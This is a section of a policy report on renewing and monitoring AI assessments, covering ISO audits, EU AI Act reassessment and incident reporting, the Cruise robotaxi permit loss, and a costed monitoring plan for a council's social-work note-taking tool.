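Technical schemes renew their results either at fixed intervals or after particular events. Management system certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, use fixed intervals, with a yearly surveillance audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for certification bodies, requires the auditor to review complaints, changes since the last visit, earlier faults and how the company refers to its certificate in public. A yearly visit can uncover problems that nobody reported, but it may come eleven months after a bad model change. The auditor checks how the company manages changes and may never look at the error rate in any one council.

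The EU's AI Act ties reassessment more to events. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same customer. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this as a change in the system's purpose or any change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. This is a better trigger than Nesta's because the word "may" means the provider has to reassess before anyone has shown that performance fell. Replacing the language model in a high-risk system would probably count. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. The weakness is that most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so they will usually also judge whether their own modifications are substantial.

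### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act also covers the time between assessments. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Some of that data has to come from deployers. The supplier of a note-taker can see how users rate its summaries (Beam reports an average of 4.5 out of 5), but it can't tell from the ratings whether the filed notes match what people said.

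Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it has told the authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early and building public trust among the aims, so the reports are meant to support acceptance as well as safety.

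It is unclear who currently has to monitor systems and report incidents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed both the high-risk requirements and the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It did not delay the monitoring and incident reporting duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that both duties already apply to providers of AI in certain regulated products. However, the regulation also provides that the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore argue that no system on sale today is covered. A deployer who wants monitoring now should write it into the contract.

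That exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve their products. They can keep selling new copies of an older system without a conformity assessment as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

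Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw a video that ended at the first stop, and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers the same day.

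Dragging a pedestrian was a safety failure that Cruise could try to repair, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. The update couldn't restore the trust Cruise lost by not telling regulators about the dragging, because they now had to wonder what else it had left out. One way to separate the safety problem from the trust problem is to ask whether a regulator would let a more candid company run the same repaired cars. If it would, the remaining problem is trust.

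The case doesn't show how much each failure contributed, because the DMV learned of the dragging and the omission together. Cruise might have lost its permits for a while even if it had described everything on the first day. But it never carried passengers without a driver in California again. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for filing incomplete crash reports with the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 after admitting to prosecutors that it had filed a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. Waymo kept its permits and has since expanded to other cities.

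A council could face both kinds of failure in one case. Suppose a note wrongly records that a client has suicidal thoughts, and a social worker files it. The council has to correct the note and find out why the check failed. It also has to tell the client about the error promptly and say what it doesn't yet know. If the client first hears about it from a journalist, a better checking procedure will do little to restore their trust.

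### A monitoring plan for a council note-taker

The plan below is for a hypothetical council where 300 social workers use the note-taker and ask roughly 1,500 people a month for permission to record. Much of the plan comes from requests made in the Magic Notes workshops, such as spot checks, a clear procedure for refusals and a way for staff to report mistakes.

| What the council measures | How often | Trigger | Owner |
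|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 50 randomly chosen filed notes, compared with the recordings | Monthly | Two or more errors | Quality assurance manager |
| Share of planted errors that social workers catch | Quarterly | Below 60% | Principal social worker |
| Share of people who refuse to be recorded | Monthly, for each team | Above 7% or below 2% | Data protection officer |
| Complaints about notes, and mistakes that staff report | Monthly | Any serious error, or twice the usual number | Complaints manager |
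| A public panel's ratings, and progress on its conditions | Yearly, and after a serious incident | Comfort with the risk falls by 15 points, or the council has not met a condition | Councillor responsible for social care |
| Serious errors in the old and new versions' drafts of the same recordings | Before each model change or major new feature | The new version is worse | Contract manager, who can block the change |

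None of the owners should be a manager whose budget depends on the time the tool saves.

The monthly spot check is good at detecting large failures. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, a sample of 50 notes will contain two or more about 9% of the time, so the council should expect about one false alarm a year. If busy teams stop checking properly and the rate rises to 4.6%, as in the earlier example, the check has a 68% chance of raising the alarm in the first month and about 90% within two months. But if the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is 26% a month, and the alarm will take nearly four months on average. After an alarm, the council should check another 200 notes before deciding whether to pause the tool.

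The refusal rate needs an upper and a lower limit. If 5% of people normally refuse, the council's overall monthly figure will vary between about 4% and 6% by chance. A single team's figure will vary more, so the council should combine several months before comparing teams. A rise might follow bad news. A fall to almost nothing is also worrying, because staff may have stopped asking properly. Even a steady rate is weak evidence of acceptance, since people who depend on the council for care may be afraid to refuse.

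Yearly panels are too small to detect slight changes in opinion. If 72% of 100 people are comfortable with the risk one year, the next year's figure could differ by about 12 points by chance alone. The panel is more useful for reading the year's monitoring results and judging whether the council has kept its promises.

Testing both versions on the same recordings makes the retest more sensitive. Suppose the old model makes a serious error on 15 of 300 recordings and the new one on 24. The error rates alone, 5% and 8%, would leave a fair chance that the models are equally good. But if both fail on the same 12 recordings, the old model fails alone on 3 and the new one on 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur less than 2% of the time. Councils delete their recordings after a month or two, so they need a permanent test set, made with actors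 or with people who agree to longer storage. The contract must also require the supplier to announce model changes in advance.

### What monitoring costs

At 20 minutes a note, the spot checks take 200 hours a year. Each retest requires reading 600 drafts, which takes another 200 hours, so two model changes a year bring the total to 600 hours. If the tool saves each of the 300 social workers an hour a week for 44 weeks, it saves 13,200 hours, and monitoring takes less than 5% of that time. A council with only 20 users would save 880 hours, and the same monitoring would take about two-thirds of them. Paying a yearly panel of 100 people at Nesta's rates would add £7,000 to £9,000, excluding staff and videos.

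Small councils can share the panel and the retests if they use the same model and similar templates. They can't share the spot checks, because these depend on how carefully each council's staff review drafts. A small council could check fewer notes, but would detect only larger failures.

Frequent retesting can also make a service less safe if it delays a better model. The council can limit the delay by agreeing the test and the pass mark with the supplier in advance, so that a new model that passes could go live within days. The AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes to systems that keep learning.

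### Signs that an assessment has lapsed

Beam was still quoting the 83% approval figure six months after the workshops. That doesn't mean the label had lapsed, but a reader couldn't tell from the percentage. Residents and buyers should be suspicious if:

- the claim has no date or version, or omits the human check that people were told about;
- the supplier can't say which model the council is using or when it last changed;
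- the supplier advertises a new feature beside a label that is older than the feature;
- the supplier displays an ISO certificate but won't give the date of its last surveillance audit (the certification body should confirm on request whether a certificate is still valid);
- the council repeats the panel's rating every year without reporting whether it has met the panel's conditions;
- the latest published spot check is several months old.
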